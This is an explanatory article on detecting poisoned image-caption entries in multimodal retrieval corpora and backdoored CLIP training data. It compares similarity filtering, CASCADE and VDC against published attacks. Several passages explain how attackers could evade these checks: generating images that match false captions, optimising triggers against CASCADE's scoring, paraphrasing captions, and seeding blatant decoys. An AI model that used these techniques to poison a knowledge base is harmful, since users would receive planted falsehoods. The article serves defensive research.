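# Cross-modal consistency checks against poisoned images and captions in multimodal retrieval

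## What is compared, and what a poisoned entry has to achieve

In multimodal retrieval-augmented generation (multimodal RAG), a model answers questions using images and texts fetched from a corpus. This lets a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) use facts that were missing from its training data or have changed since, but it also makes the answer depend on what the corpus contains. Many corpora draw on sites where strangers can post or edit, so someone can plant an entry there to influence the answer, which researchers call knowledge poisoning. One proposed defence, the consistency check, flags an entry when the image, its caption and the user's query do not agree.

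*MM-POISONRAG* (Ha, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks what colour of dress Jennie wore at the 2023 Met Gala. The correct answer in the example is black. An attacker adds an entry to the corpus to make the system answer white.

### From the corpus to the answer

The corpus consists of entries, each of them one image with a caption or other text attached. An encoder turns each image into a vector, called its embedding. The best-known encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and both produce vectors of the same length, so that software can compare a picture directly with a sentence. Training turns the vectors of a true pair towards each other and pushes the vectors of mismatched pairs apart. The measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors $u$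 and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed.

When the dress question arrives, CLIP's text network embeds it and the retriever ranks the entries by cosine similarity. In the system that Ha and colleagues built, this ranking compares the query with the images only, and the captions are used later. *Hidden in the Metadata* (Edemacu and Shokri, 2026) instead assumes a hybrid score, a weighted sum of the query-image and query-caption similarities. In *Poisoned-MRAG* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), the query is a photograph plus a question about it, and the retriever compares that pair with each stored pair.

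Some systems then rerank the retrieved entries. Ha and colleagues ask a vision-language model whether the image in each of the top five entries is relevant to the question, and sort the entries by the probability the model assigns to "Yes". The best one or two go to the generator, the vision-language model that writes the answer. Errors are common even with no attacker. In a test on 125 questions from the benchmark MultimodalQA that two vision-language models had both failed to answer unaided, CLIP without reranking put the right entry first for 83.2% of the questions, and the generator answered 59.2% of them correctly.

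### Why a good match scores about a third

A newcomer might expect a photograph and an accurate caption of it to have a cosine near 1. They do not come close. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, who proposed CLIP's cosine as a way to grade captions, generally saw values between roughly 0 and 0.4, and never a negative one. Their published score multiplies the cosine by 2.5 to stretch it over the range from 0 to 1, so a cosine of 0.25 and a CLIPScore of 0.625 are the same result. (Image-caption similarity below always means the plain cosine.)

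The ceiling is low because of how the shared space is laid out. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) embedded 5,000 image-caption pairs from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human-written descriptions, and found all the images in one region and all the texts in another. The centres of the two regions lay 0.82 apart on a sphere of radius 1, a separation they called the modality gap. They argue that each network's outputs fall within a narrow cone from random initialisation, that the two networks start with different cones, and that training keeps the cones apart. When they manually shifted the two sets of embeddings towards each other, CLIP's training loss went up.

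Researchers dispute the role of initialisation in the modality gap. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) summarises later experiments in which neither the starting weights nor differences in the data accounted for the gap. The gap persists in newer encoders. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) reports a distance between the image and text centres of 0.82 for CLIP on MSCOCO, 1.04 for Google's SigLIP and 1.05 for SigLIP 2. Despite their larger gaps, SigLIP and SigLIP 2 matched images to captions correctly 81% of the time when choosing from 256 candidates, compared with 71% for CLIP. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026), the gap narrows fairly steadily as either the image or the text network grows, but widens slightly at the largest sizes.

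Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics*, explain how matching can work so well at such low scores. Retrieval only needs the right caption to score higher than the wrong ones, whether its score is 0.3 or 0.9. In a model they trained the way CLIP was trained, true MSCOCO pairs had an average cosine of 0.334, an angle of about 70 degrees. With a training objective that closes the modality gap, the average rose to 0.77, but the share of correct first matches fell from 74.6% to 70.3%.

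The gap is a bigger problem for a consistency check than for a retriever, because the check judges one entry at a time and so needs an absolute cut-off. A cut-off is still possible, since Grassucci and colleagues found that the gap shifts all pairs by nearly the same amount, which mostly changes where the cut-off should be. But the right cut-off differs from encoder to encoder, and the margin for error is small. They report a variance of 0.005 for true pairs, or a standard deviation of about 0.07, which is a wide spread on a scale that runs from 0 to 0.4.

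### The two conditions

Liu and colleagues, who adapt an earlier analysis of text-only poisoning, state what an attacker's entry $P$ must do for a query $Q$. The retrieval condition is that $P$ resembles the query more than any honest entry $D$ in the corpus does:

$$\mathrm{Sim}(f(Q),f(P))>\mathrm{Sim}(f(Q),f(D))\quad\text{for every } D$$

Here $f$ is the encoder. This is stricter than necessary, since a place among the few entries that the retriever passes on is enough. The generation condition is that the generator, given $P$ alone, returns the attacker's answer $A$:

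$$\mathrm{VLM}(Q,P)=A$$

In the dress example, the planted entry has to outrank the genuine photographs of Jennie at the gala and then make the generator answer "white".

Either condition can fail while the other is met. Liu and colleagues planted pairs whose text argued for the wrong answer but whose images were not fitted to the query. Among the 481,782 entries of the InfoSeek corpus, these pairs had a retrieval success rate of 1%, and the generator's accuracy stayed at 94%. Ha and colleagues found the opposite failure on WebQA, a benchmark where the generator reads two entries per question. An attacker with access to the retriever got the planted entry retrieved for 99.8% of 1,261 questions, but the generator gave the attacker's answer for only 23.0%. On MultimodalQA, where the generator reads a single entry, the figures were 88.8% and 56.8%. Ha and colleagues attribute the difference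 to the honest entry that can be retrieved alongside the planted one.

Reranking does not reliably stop poisoned entries, because it tests relevance, and a false entry about a dress is still relevant to a question about that dress. In Ha and colleagues' study, when the attacker had no access to any part of the system, reranking by image and caption raised the share of MultimodalQA questions for which the planted entry reached the generator from 36.0% to 55.2%.

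Attack success rates are hard to compare across the studies because they count different things. Ha and colleagues report the share of all test questions for which the system gives the attacker's answer. Liu and colleagues use 50 questions per corpus and let GPT-4o judge whether the answer matches. Edemacu and Shokri count a success when the generator's answer appears word for word in the planted caption. In one of their configurations (SigLIP with the generator BLIP-2, on WebQA), the success rate is 25.4%, but the retriever fetched the planted caption for only 11.4% of queries, so some of those successes probably had nothing to do with the attack.

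Neither condition concerns whether the planted image and caption agree, so any disagreement between them is a by-product of the attacker's method. An attacker who captions a real photograph of the black dress "white" creates a contradiction inside the entry, but can avoid it by generating a picture of a white dress to match the caption, as Ha and colleagues do.

### Which comparisons a check can make, and when

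A check can use the image, the stored caption and sometimes the query. It can also have a model write a new caption for the image and compare this generated caption with the stored one. The table shows what a perfect version of each comparison would find in the dress example.

| Comparison | Needs the query | Real photo of the black dress, caption says white | Generated photo of a white dress, caption says white |
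|---|---|---|---|
| Image with caption | No | Conflict over colour | Agreement |
| Stored caption with generated caption | No | Conflict over colour | Agreement |
| Image with query | Yes | Agreement on subject | Agreement on subject |
| Caption with query | Yes | Agreement on subject | Agreement on subject |

The query does not name a colour, so the last two rows cannot distinguish white from black. They can only reveal an entry that is off topic.

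Scores from different rows also can't be compared directly, because captions and queries are both text and lie on the same side of the modality gap, while images lie on the other. When Grassucci and colleagues used a text query to search a single CLIP-style index of images and captions, all the nearest results were texts. A cosine of 0.4 would therefore be high for an image and its caption but could be unremarkable for a caption and a query, so each comparison needs its own cut-off.

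A check that doesn't need the query can run when an entry joins the corpus. Comparing embeddings is fast enough for this. Hessel and colleagues scored about 4,000 pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card, and at that rate the whole InfoSeek corpus would take around two hours. But Edemacu and Shokri consider attackers who rewrite the captions of entries already in the corpus, so the check would have to run again after every edit. Alternatively, the operator can wait until retrieval and check only the few entries fetched for a query. The check can then use the query, and with five entries instead of half a million, the operator can run slower tests, such as writing new captions or asking questions about the image, although checking at this stage delays every answer.

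### Measuring detection

Most checks produce a score and flag entries on the wrong side of a threshold. In an invented example, five honest entries have image-caption similarities of 0.38, 0.34, 0.31, 0.27 and 0.22, four poisoned ones have 0.29, 0.24, 0.20 and 0.16, and the check flags everything below the threshold. The detection rate is the share of poisoned entries it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest entries it flags.

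| Threshold | Poisoned entries flagged | Detection rate | Honest entries flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.30 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 2 of 5 | 40% |

Moving the threshold to catch more poisoned entries also flags more honest ones, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate. A check that flagged entries at random could reach any detection rate, but its false positive rate would be just as high. Evaluations usually fix the false positive rate on honest data first, then measure how many poisoned entries the check catches. Ha and colleagues fix theirs at 5%, a setting at which random flagging would catch 5% of poisoned entries. Applied to all of InfoSeek on admission, the same setting would flag about 24,000 honest entries.

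AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds as the probability that the check rates a random poisoned entry as more suspect than a random honest one. In the example, the poisoned entry has the lower similarity in 17 of the 4 × 5 = 20 possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC is useful for comparing checks, but it includes thresholds that nobody would use. For an operator who can tolerate very few false alarms, the detection rate at a threshold that meets that limit is more informative, and here it is only 50%.

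### Three views of the check

The argument for consistency checks is that a mismatch between an image and its caption is a useful sign of poisoning. An attacker's entry must both match a query and assert something false, so its caption will probably fit the image less well than an honest caption would. On this view, even an imperfect check is worth using because it takes little compute and makes the attacker do more work.

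A second view is that attackers can make an image and its caption agree whenever they need to. The retrieval and generation conditions leave them free to choose a matching pair, and the generated white dress shows that this may take little effort. If this view is right, the detection rate measured on careless attacks is almost useless for predicting how often the check would catch attackers who expect it.

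The remaining objection is that images and captions in honest entries may disagree so often that the check's false positive rate would be impractically high. People write captions to add names, dates and occasions that no picture shows, and Hessel and colleagues found that their score performed relatively poorly on news captions. This objection would hold even if every attacker were careless.

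## The case for embedding similarity as a sign of poisoning

Developers discarded badly matched image-caption pairs to clean training data before anyone did it for security. Models like CLIP need more images than people could caption by hand, so developers usually rely on alt text, the short description that a web page can attach to an image. Much of it has little to do with the picture.

Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021), in *LAION-400M*, collected image links and alt text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They embedded each image and its text with CLIP and dropped every pair with a cosine similarity below 0.3, a threshold they chose by looking at examples. The non-profit group LAION publicly released the remaining 413 million or so pairs. For the much larger *LAION-5B* (2022), the group set the cut-off at 0.28 for English text and 0.26 for everything else, which removed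 around 90% of the original 50 billion pairs.

Similarity filtering then became a standard baseline. *DataComp* (2023), a benchmark for comparing methods of selecting training data, includes a version that keeps the best-matched 30% of the pool. According to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), the similarity cut-off for that share is 0.281 with CLIP ViT-B/32 and 0.243 with the larger CLIP ViT-L/14.

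The filter tests only whether a caption fits its image. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) recounts that LAION-5B still contained an estimated 700 million duplicate images after filtering. It also contained links to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION later released a cleaned version with about 5.5 billion pairs.

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, noted that automated cleaning of datasets of web images and captions is meant to remove obvious label noise, not to provide security. When they planted three poisoned image-caption pairs among the 3 million in Conceptual Captions, a dataset of web images with cleaned alt text, the trained model gave a chosen image the attacker's label in 40% of trials. About 300 poisoned pairs were enough for a backdoor that worked half the time.

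### Similarity as a defence

Yang, He and colleagues (2022; published at ICML 2023), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, used the cleaning step as a defence. They attacked an image search engine built on CLIP, aiming to make searches for sheep return aeroplanes. They added 125 pairs, each a caption about sheep with a photograph of an aeroplane, which made up 0.08% of the training set. After fine-tuning on this data, the model put an aeroplane among the first ten results for 93.6% of sheep queries, compared with 20.0% for a model trained on clean data.

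The defence computes the image-caption similarity of every training pair and removes those below a threshold. The defender doesn't know which pairs are poisoned, so Yang and colleagues suggest labelling a random sample by hand to set the threshold. They scored the pairs with a different version of CLIP from the one under attack. Clean pairs clustered around a cosine of 0.25 and poisoned pairs around 0.15, so they removed pairs below 0.20. A model fine-tuned on the remaining pairs put an aeroplane in the top ten for only 1.6% of sheep queries. It did almost as well as the clean model on ordinary searches, ranking the correct caption in the top ten for 97.8% of images, against 98.4%.

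Yang and colleagues do not report how many honest pairs the filter removed. Losing honest pairs matters less in training than in retrieval, because a model can learn what a sheep looks like from the sheep images that remain, whereas a discarded entry in a retrieval corpus may be the only one that answers a user's question. LAION discarded nine in ten pairs and still had a useful training dataset. The honest pairs here averaged 0.25, which is below every cut-off LAION used, so allowing for the different CLIP version, LAION's filter would probably have discarded most of these human-written captions.

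### Why backdoors tend to produce mismatched pairs

The argument for similarity is strongest against backdoors, because the mismatch between image and caption helps the attack work. In the standard construction, described by Carlini and Terzis, the attacker stamps the same small patch on many different images and gives them captions about a target such as basketball. Training then moves each image's embedding towards that of its caption. Because the images have only the patch in common, the easiest thing for the image network to learn is to associate the patch with basketball. The model then classifies any image with the patch as basketball.

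Attackers usually choose images without regard to the target, because a network is less likely to learn the trigger patch if it can match images to captions by their content. With photographs of basketball games and captions about basketball, for example, it could use the ball and the players. In the tests for *CleanCLIP* (2023), a defence that repairs a backdoored model by further training, the attacker picks 1,500 random images from Conceptual Captions, adds the trigger and replaces each caption with one about the target class. A random web image rarely shows the target, so nearly all these captions are unrelated to their images, such as a caption about a cat on a picture of a deer.

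A defender can check embedding similarity without knowing the trigger, the target or the number of poisoned pairs. The check needs only an ordinary pre-trained encoder and runs before training, when removing a pair is still easy.

But a backdoor can work without the mismatch. *CleanCLIP* also tests a label-consistent attack, in which the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already show the target and leaves their captions unchanged. In a later experiment on the same dataset, without data filtering, this backdoor worked on 83.58% of test images, compared with 100% for a plain patch on random images.

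### How well plain similarity separates the pairs

That experiment comes from *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, in which Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested plain image-caption similarity against nine backdoor attacks. They poisoned 0.5% of Conceptual Captions, or about 16,500 of its 3.3 million pairs, and in most tests the target was "banana". The attacks differ mainly in the trigger. For instance, BadNets uses a fixed patch, while WaNet warps the image slightly.

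Plain similarity had an average AUROC of 0.9614 and scored above 0.99 on seven of the nine attacks. It ranked pairs far better than two more elaborate baselines. ABL, which looks for training examples that a model learns suspiciously fast, averaged 0.5811, and SafeCLIP, which separates safe from risky pairs during training, averaged 0.7004. But when Chen and colleagues set the threshold to catch every poisoned pair, plain similarity also flagged 45.84% of the clean ones.

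These two results look contradictory, but they summarise different parts of the same ranking. For each poisoned pair $p$, let $h(p)$ be the share of honest pairs that match even less well than $p$ does. Leaving ties aside,

$$\text{AUROC}=1-\operatorname{mean}_p\,h(p),\qquad \text{false positive rate at full detection}=\max_p\,h(p)$$

So AUROC depends on the typical poisoned pair, while the false positive rate at full detection depends entirely on the best-matching one. If 99 of 100 poisoned pairs match worse than every honest pair, and the last matches better than 34% of the honest pairs, the AUROC is 0.9966, but catching that last pair means flagging 34% of the honest data. The figures for BadNets are almost the same, with an AUROC of 0.9964 and a false positive rate of 34.11%. Among about 16,500 randomly chosen images, a few will match a caption about bananas by chance.

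The formulas can also be used to check published figures. An average can't exceed a maximum, so the AUROC can't be lower than 1 minus the false positive rate at full detection. The reported figures for DAO, a baseline that looks for pairs in unusually sparse neighbourhoods of the embedding space, break this rule. Chen and colleagues report that DAO flagged 3.33% of honest pairs at full detection of the Blended attack, which implies an AUROC of at least 0.967, but they report an AUROC of 0.8450. At least one of the two numbers must be wrong, and the BadNets figures for DAO conflict in the same way, so its results can't be used to compare it with the other methods.

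Plain similarity had its lowest AUROC on the label-consistent attack (0.7864), as expected from the argument about mismatch. It also did poorly on BadCLIP (0.9010), in which the attacker optimises the trigger in CLIP's embedding space. BadCLIP had the highest false positive rate when every poisoned sample was detected, 64.77%.

Few defenders would discard half their data to catch every poisoned pair. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested the same score on 19 attacks at a more realistic setting, with about 5% of honest pairs flagged. The score caught 97.40% of the poisoned pairs in a patch backdoor, 99.68% in the attack by Yang and colleagues and 100% in a targeted poisoning attack. Its average over all 19 attacks was only 36.54%, with more than 93% of the poison caught in six attacks and less than 20% in twelve. It caught nothing, which is worse than flagging at random, in Shadowcast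 and MP-Nav, two attacks on the fine-tuning of vision-language models in which text and image stay plausible together.

One of the six successes is doubtful. Li and colleagues report a detection rate of 97.73% on BadCLIP, but in their separate experiment on five attacks, including BadCLIP, the score never detected more than 13% at a false positive rate of 5%. The other five successes are enough to show that similarity works very well when the attacker pairs images with unrelated text, but they are little evidence of how well it works against other attacks.

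### How CASCADE refines the comparison

Chen and colleagues built CASCADE to reduce the false alarms. It has two stages, and only stage one compares images with captions.

Some images match every caption poorly, which makes a single cut-off unreliable, and stage one corrects for this. It passes CLIP's embedding of the image through a small network taken from ClipCap, a captioning model. The network predicts a text embedding, roughly the one a fitting caption would have, and CASCADE never writes the caption out. The network was trained to work with a language model and had no direct target in CLIP's text space, so the method depends on Chen and colleagues' assumption that the prediction is close enough to be useful.

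CASCADE then computes two similarities. One is the usual cosine between the image and its stored caption, and the other is the cosine between the image and the predicted text embedding. With $x$ for the image embedding, $t$ for the caption embedding and $\hat t$ for the prediction, the score is the difference between them:

$$\Delta=\left|\cos(x,\hat t)-\cos(x,t)\right|$$

These invented values show what the correction can do:

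| Pair | Image with stored caption | Image with predicted text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photo of a deer, honest caption | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| Blurred photo of a warehouse, honest caption | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Clear photo of a deer, caption about a banana | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

Plain similarity makes the clean warehouse pair look more suspicious than the poisoned deer pair. The difference between a good caption's score and the actual caption's score ranks them correctly, because even a good caption for the warehouse would score only 0.22.

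Next, CASCADE sorts the pairs by fitting a Gaussian mixture, a sum of three bell curves, to the differences across the whole dataset. Clean pairs should dominate the curve with the lowest average. CASCADE accepts a pair as clean if, under the fitted model, its probability of belonging to that curve is above 80%. The 100 pairs with the largest differences become the reference set of suspected poisons. The remaining pairs stay unclassified and go on to stage two.

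Stage two ignores the images. Its premise is that poisoned captions resemble one another, since they all promote the same target, while honest captions are about all sorts of things. For each undecided caption $t$, CASCADE computes the average distance from the $q=100$ reference captions $t_1,\dots,t_q$:

$$A(t)=1-\frac{1}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q}\cos(t,t_j)$$

A low value means that the caption looks like the suspected poisons. To decide how low is too low, CASCADE uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that converts a score into a decision with a known error rate by ranking it among reference examples. Each reference caption $i$ first gets a score $\alpha_i$ of its own, its average distance from the other 99. The p-value of the undecided caption is then

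$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i:\alpha_i\ge A(t)\}}{q+1}$$

CASCADE clears the pair as honest if $p$ is at most a chosen level $\epsilon$, and flags it otherwise. With $\epsilon=0.05$, it clears a pair only if at most four of the 100 reference captions lie at least as far from the rest of the set as the pair's caption does.

The gain over plain similarity is large:

| Attack | Plain similarity, AUROC | Plain similarity, false positives at full detection | CASCADE, AUROC | CASCADE, false positives at full detection |
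|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.9964 | 34.11% | 0.9999 | 3.54% |
| Label-consistent | 0.7864 | 40.26% | 0.9453 | 11.51% |
| BadCLIP | 0.9010 | 64.77% | 0.9358 | 15.44% |
| Average of all nine | 0.9614 | 45.84% | 0.9867 | 5.79% |

Models trained on the filtered data were nearly as accurate as models trained on clean data (58.17% against 59.69% on ImageNet, a standard image classification test). Chen and colleagues define attack success rate as the share of test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class when they carry the trigger. Filtering cut the average rate from 80.37% to 0.12%, compared with 0.46% after InverTune, which repairs the model after training. CASCADE added about 12 minutes to a training run. It also worked well on three other datasets, with AUROCs between 0.9554 and 0.9921, and when the poisoned share rose to 10%, with AUROCs of at least 0.9678.

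Most of the improvement seems to come from stage two. On its own, stage one reached high precision only when it caught almost none of the poison. Training only on the pairs that stage one accepted gave an accuracy of 30.15%, because so few remained. Some of those pairs were still poisoned, since the BadCLIP backdoor worked on 89.27% of test images after this training and the label-consistent one on 36.72%. Comparing images with captions is good enough to find 100 pairs that are nearly all poisoned, and stage two then uses the resemblance between captions to find others.

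With both stages, BadCLIP's success rate fell from 89.27% to 0.26%. This is hard to explain, because in the published procedure stage two never re-examines the pairs that stage one accepted, so any poison among them stays in the training set. The clean pairs that stage two recovered may have diluted the poison enough to disable the backdoor, but Chen and colleagues don't test this.

### What the conformal guarantee covers

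Conformal methods for detecting anomalies usually use normal data as the reference set, so their guarantee limits false alarms. CASCADE uses suspected poisons instead, so its guarantee limits how often poisoned pairs are cleared by mistake. If an undecided pair is poisoned and comes from the same distribution as the reference set, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking. The chance that it falls among the five most distant, and so gets cleared, is 5/101, or just under 5%.

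The guarantee therefore bounds missed poisons but not false alarms. The number of clean pairs CASCADE flags depends on how many clean captions resemble the poisoned ones, so a banana attack on a dataset full of fruit could cause many false alarms. The 5.79% figure was measured on one dataset. The bound also applies only to pairs that reach stage two, so it does not cover poison that stage one accepted.

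It also assumes exchangeability, which here means that the undecided poisoned pair and the reference pairs could swap places without changing the statistics. A random sample of poisoned pairs would satisfy this, but CASCADE's reference set is the 100 pairs with the most extreme scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this selection does not strictly meet the condition. In its defence, they report that 92% to 98% of the reference pairs were truly poisoned, depending on the attack.

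That shows the reference set contains few clean pairs, but not that its pairs are typical of the poisoned ones. In a simple backdoor this may not matter, because the attacker combines stock captions with random images. An extreme pair is then probably extreme because of its image, and its caption is much like the other poisoned captions. But an attacker could exploit the selection by planting some blatant mismatches along with subtler pairs whose captions use different wording. The blatant pairs would fill the reference set, and the subtler captions might then be far enough from it to pass as clean. Chen and colleagues ran a related test with three targets attacked at once. The AUROC stayed between 0.982 and 0.994, but all three attacks used the same kind of poison.

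### Attacks designed against CASCADE

Chen and colleagues also tried attacks designed with knowledge of the defence. To weaken stage one, they optimised the trigger so that adding it to any image would move the image's embedding towards the average embedding of the target captions, while trying to keep the change to each pixel within 8 of 255 brightness levels. To weaken stage two, they varied the captions by paraphrasing the stock sentences or replacing them with independently written descriptions of the target.

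| Attack | AUROC | False positives at full detection | Attack success without CASCADE | Attack success with CASCADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised trigger, stock captions | 0.9577 | 8.76% | 90.26% | 8.49% |
| Optimised trigger, paraphrased captions | 0.9475 | 10.99% | 82.43% | 9.60% |
| Optimised trigger, new descriptions | 0.9385 | 11.38% | 78.69% | 11.03% |

CASCADE still removed most of the effect when the captions were less alike, and the backdoor worked less often with these captions even without any defence. This is some of the best evidence that evading detection weakens the attack. However, false positives at full detection roughly doubled from the average of 5.79%, and attack success after filtering rose from almost nothing to about one image in ten.

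These are probably not the strongest attacks available. The optimisation uses CLIP's embeddings and does not include the ClipCap network that stage one uses to compute its prediction. Chen and colleagues suspect that stage one held up because the attack targeted a different embedding space from the defence's. ClipCap is public, so an attacker could include it in the optimisation and minimise the difference $\Delta$ directly. BadCLIP (2024), which was not designed against CASCADE, already causes a higher false positive rate (15.44%) than any of the three adaptive attacks.

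### From training data to retrieval

A retrieval corpus lacks most of what CASCADE relies on. Stage two needs a group of poisoned captions about the same target, and training attacks provide one because a network usually learns a backdoor from many repetitions. Chen and colleagues tested poisoned shares of 0.3% (about 10,000 pairs) and above, but the group can be much smaller. When they deliberately spoiled a reference set of 50 pairs so that only ten were poisoned, the AUROC was still between 0.8752 and 0.9217, depending on the attack. But even some training attacks use fewer than ten poisoned pairs, such as the three-pair attack by Carlini and Terzis.

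In retrieval, an attacker may need only one entry for each targeted question, because the generator reads the entry directly instead of learning from repeated examples. If the attacker targets many questions, the planted captions will cover many different subjects, so they won't form a group either. Chen and colleagues also note that CASCADE does not readily extend to checks made while a model is in use, or to data that keeps growing. Both limitations apply to a corpus that strangers can edit.

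The remaining option is to compare each image with its own caption, either by plain similarity or with the correction from stage one. There is less reason to expect a mismatch here too, because a retrieval attacker, unlike a backdoor attacker, gains nothing from attaching captions to unrelated images. The same filter has failed on retrieval corpora when attackers chose images that matched their captions. If someone plants one false entry about Jennie's dress, the 100 most suspicious pairs in the corpus will include at least 99 honest ones, and stage two would mostly search for captions that resemble those.

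## The case for comparing content with generated captions and questions

A similarity score doesn't show which part of a caption is wrong. "Jennie in a black dress" and "Jennie in a white dress" differ only in the dress's color, and their embeddings may barely differ. Edemacu and Shokri found that similarity scores for their planted captions and for the honest captions of the same images had nearly the same distribution in every retriever they tested.

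Supporters of consistency checks can reply that this is a fault of embeddings and that the comparison itself is sound. A generated caption describes the image in words, so software can look for the conflicting detail, which it can't do with the embedding that Chen and colleagues predict in CASCADE. The checks below produce sentences or yes-or-no answers from the stored entry alone, without the user's query.

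### How VDC works

*VDC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known check of this kind, the Versatile Data Cleanser. It cleans training data for image classifiers, where each image has a short label such as "koala" instead of a caption. It looks for both backdoor poison and ordinary labelling mistakes, because in both cases the label doesn't match the image.

The first of its three modules generates the questions. Two are general requests taken from a list of templates, such as "Describe the image briefly." ChatGPT writes the others, which are yes-or-no questions about the label that should be answered yes if the label is correct. For "koala", one question is whether the object has a round face with large, fluffy ears.

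The second module passes the image and the questions to InstructBLIP, a vision-language model. The third module marks the answers. For a yes-or-no question it searches the answer for the word "yes" or "no", and for a description it has ChatGPT judge whether the description and the label refer to the same object. The score of an image is the share of its $N$ answers that fit the label:

$$s=\frac{\text{number of answers that fit the label}}{N}$$

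VDC flags the image if $s$ is below 0.5. The general questions in effect compare a generated caption with the stored label. Zhu and colleagues found that detection was worse with either type of question alone than with both, and that the label-specific questions contributed slightly more.

### What VDC detected

Zhu and colleagues ran six backdoor attacks on three datasets: CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten classes), ImageNet-100 (100 classes of ordinary photographs) and ImageNet-Dog (ten breeds of dog). Each attack poisoned between 9% and 10% of the images and changed their labels to a target class. For comparison, they flagged images whose CLIP similarity to the phrase "a photo of" plus the label was below 0.2.

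| Dataset | VDC, detection rate | VDC, false positive rate | CLIP, detection rate | CLIP, false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.91% | 2.75% | 40.5% | 1.98% |
| ImageNet-100 | 99.94% | 1.55% | 78.5% | 1.84% |
| ImageNet-Dog | 98.68% | 4.12% | 8.4% | 3.23% |

These detection rates are averages over the six attacks. Zhu and colleagues did not tune the CLIP cut-off for each dataset, but the false positive rates are close enough for a rough comparison. The dog images are the most relevant to the dress example, because a picture of one breed matches the name of another in almost every respect. CLIP missed more than 90% of these errors, while VDC caught nearly all of them.

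Unlike CASCADE, VDC judges each image separately, so it doesn't need a group of similar poisons. When Zhu and colleagues cut the poisoned share of CIFAR-10 to 0.9%, VDC still caught at least 99.56% of the poisoned images in every attack. It also found wrong labels on images without a trigger. When 40% of the labels were wrong, it caught 91.97% to 99.60% of the wrong labels, depending on the dataset and the type of error, but its false positive rate on the dog images rose to 7.90%.

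These results are from 2023, and newer models have since surpassed the ones used. Detection stayed above 96% on CIFAR-10 when Zhu and colleagues replaced InstructBLIP with Otter, so the method doesn't depend on one particular model. A bigger concern is that they tested labels, not captions. If someone labels a cat "airplane", nearly every question about aeroplanes gets an answer that doesn't match the label, whereas a poisoned caption can be true apart from one word.

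### One false word in a caption

Suppose an attacker attaches the caption "Jennie wearing a white dress at the 2023 Met Gala" to the real photograph of the black dress. With six questions, as in VDC's CIFAR-10 tests, the result might be:

| Question | Answer from the image | Fits the caption |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the image briefly. | A woman in a black dress | No |
| Describe the image in detail. | A woman in a long black dress at a formal event | No |
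| Is there a woman in the image? | Yes | Yes |
| Is she wearing a dress? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the dress white? | No | No |
| Does the setting look like a formal event? | Yes | Yes |

The score is 3/6, or 0.5, and VDC flags only scores below 0.5, so the entry passes. Under VDC's actual instructions, ChatGPT judges only whether the description and the label refer to the same object, so both descriptions would probably count as fitting and raise the score to 5/6.

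The obvious repair is to flag an entry if any single answer contradicts the caption. This catches the white dress but makes the check much more sensitive to the model's own mistakes. If the model wrongly answers 2% of the questions about honest entries, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in six questions is

$$1-(1-0.02)^6\approx 11.4\%$$

VDC flags an honest entry only when at least four of its six answers are wrong, which would happen about twice in a million entries if mistakes were independent. VDC's measured false positive rates are far higher because mistakes cluster on difficult images. The voting rule still keeps false alarms low, but it also lets through entries with a single false detail.

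Comparing whole captions has a similar problem because a generated caption can conflict with the stored one only on details it mentions. For example, "a woman on a staircase" gives no evidence about her dress. Attackers can exploit such omissions by editing a small part of the image, as in *Vis-Poison* (2026).

### Three kinds of claim

Several recent methods split the caption into short claims and test each one separately. *FINEMATCH* (2024) had already set models the task of picking out the mismatched phrases in a caption and correcting them. In *VisExMEM* (2026), each claim has a type, such as object, attribute, action or count, and a detector finds the region of the image that the claim is about. A vision-language model then judges the claim from that region together with the full image. With $s_i^Y$ and $s_i^N$ for the average log-probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no", the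 support for claim $i$ is

$$q_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i^Y-s_i^N)}}$$

*VisExMEM* scores captions for quality, so it averages the support over all claims. The average is a poor choice for security because it can stay high even when one claim is false. If nine claims have a support of 0.96 and the false one has 0.04, the average is still 0.87. A defender should look at the least supported claim instead, which is possible because the method keeps a record for each claim.

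How the check splits the caption also matters. *PDA* (2026), a defence against images altered to mislead a model, reduces a caption to five fields: the main subject, how many there are, one other object, the relation between them and the type of scene. None covers colour, so a check built on these fields would not test whether the dress is white.

A claim can also be one that the image neither supports nor refutes. *Atomic Visual Entailment* (2026) uses three labels for this: entailment, contradiction and neutral. The planted caption on the real photograph contains all three kinds:

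| Claim | What the photograph does | Evidence of tampering |
|---|---|---|
| The picture shows a woman | Confirms it | No |
| She is wearing a dress | Confirms it | No |
| The dress is white | Contradicts it | Yes |
| The woman is Jennie | Cannot show it, unless the model recognises her | No |
| The event is the Met Gala | Cannot show it | No |
| The year is 2023 | Cannot show it | No |

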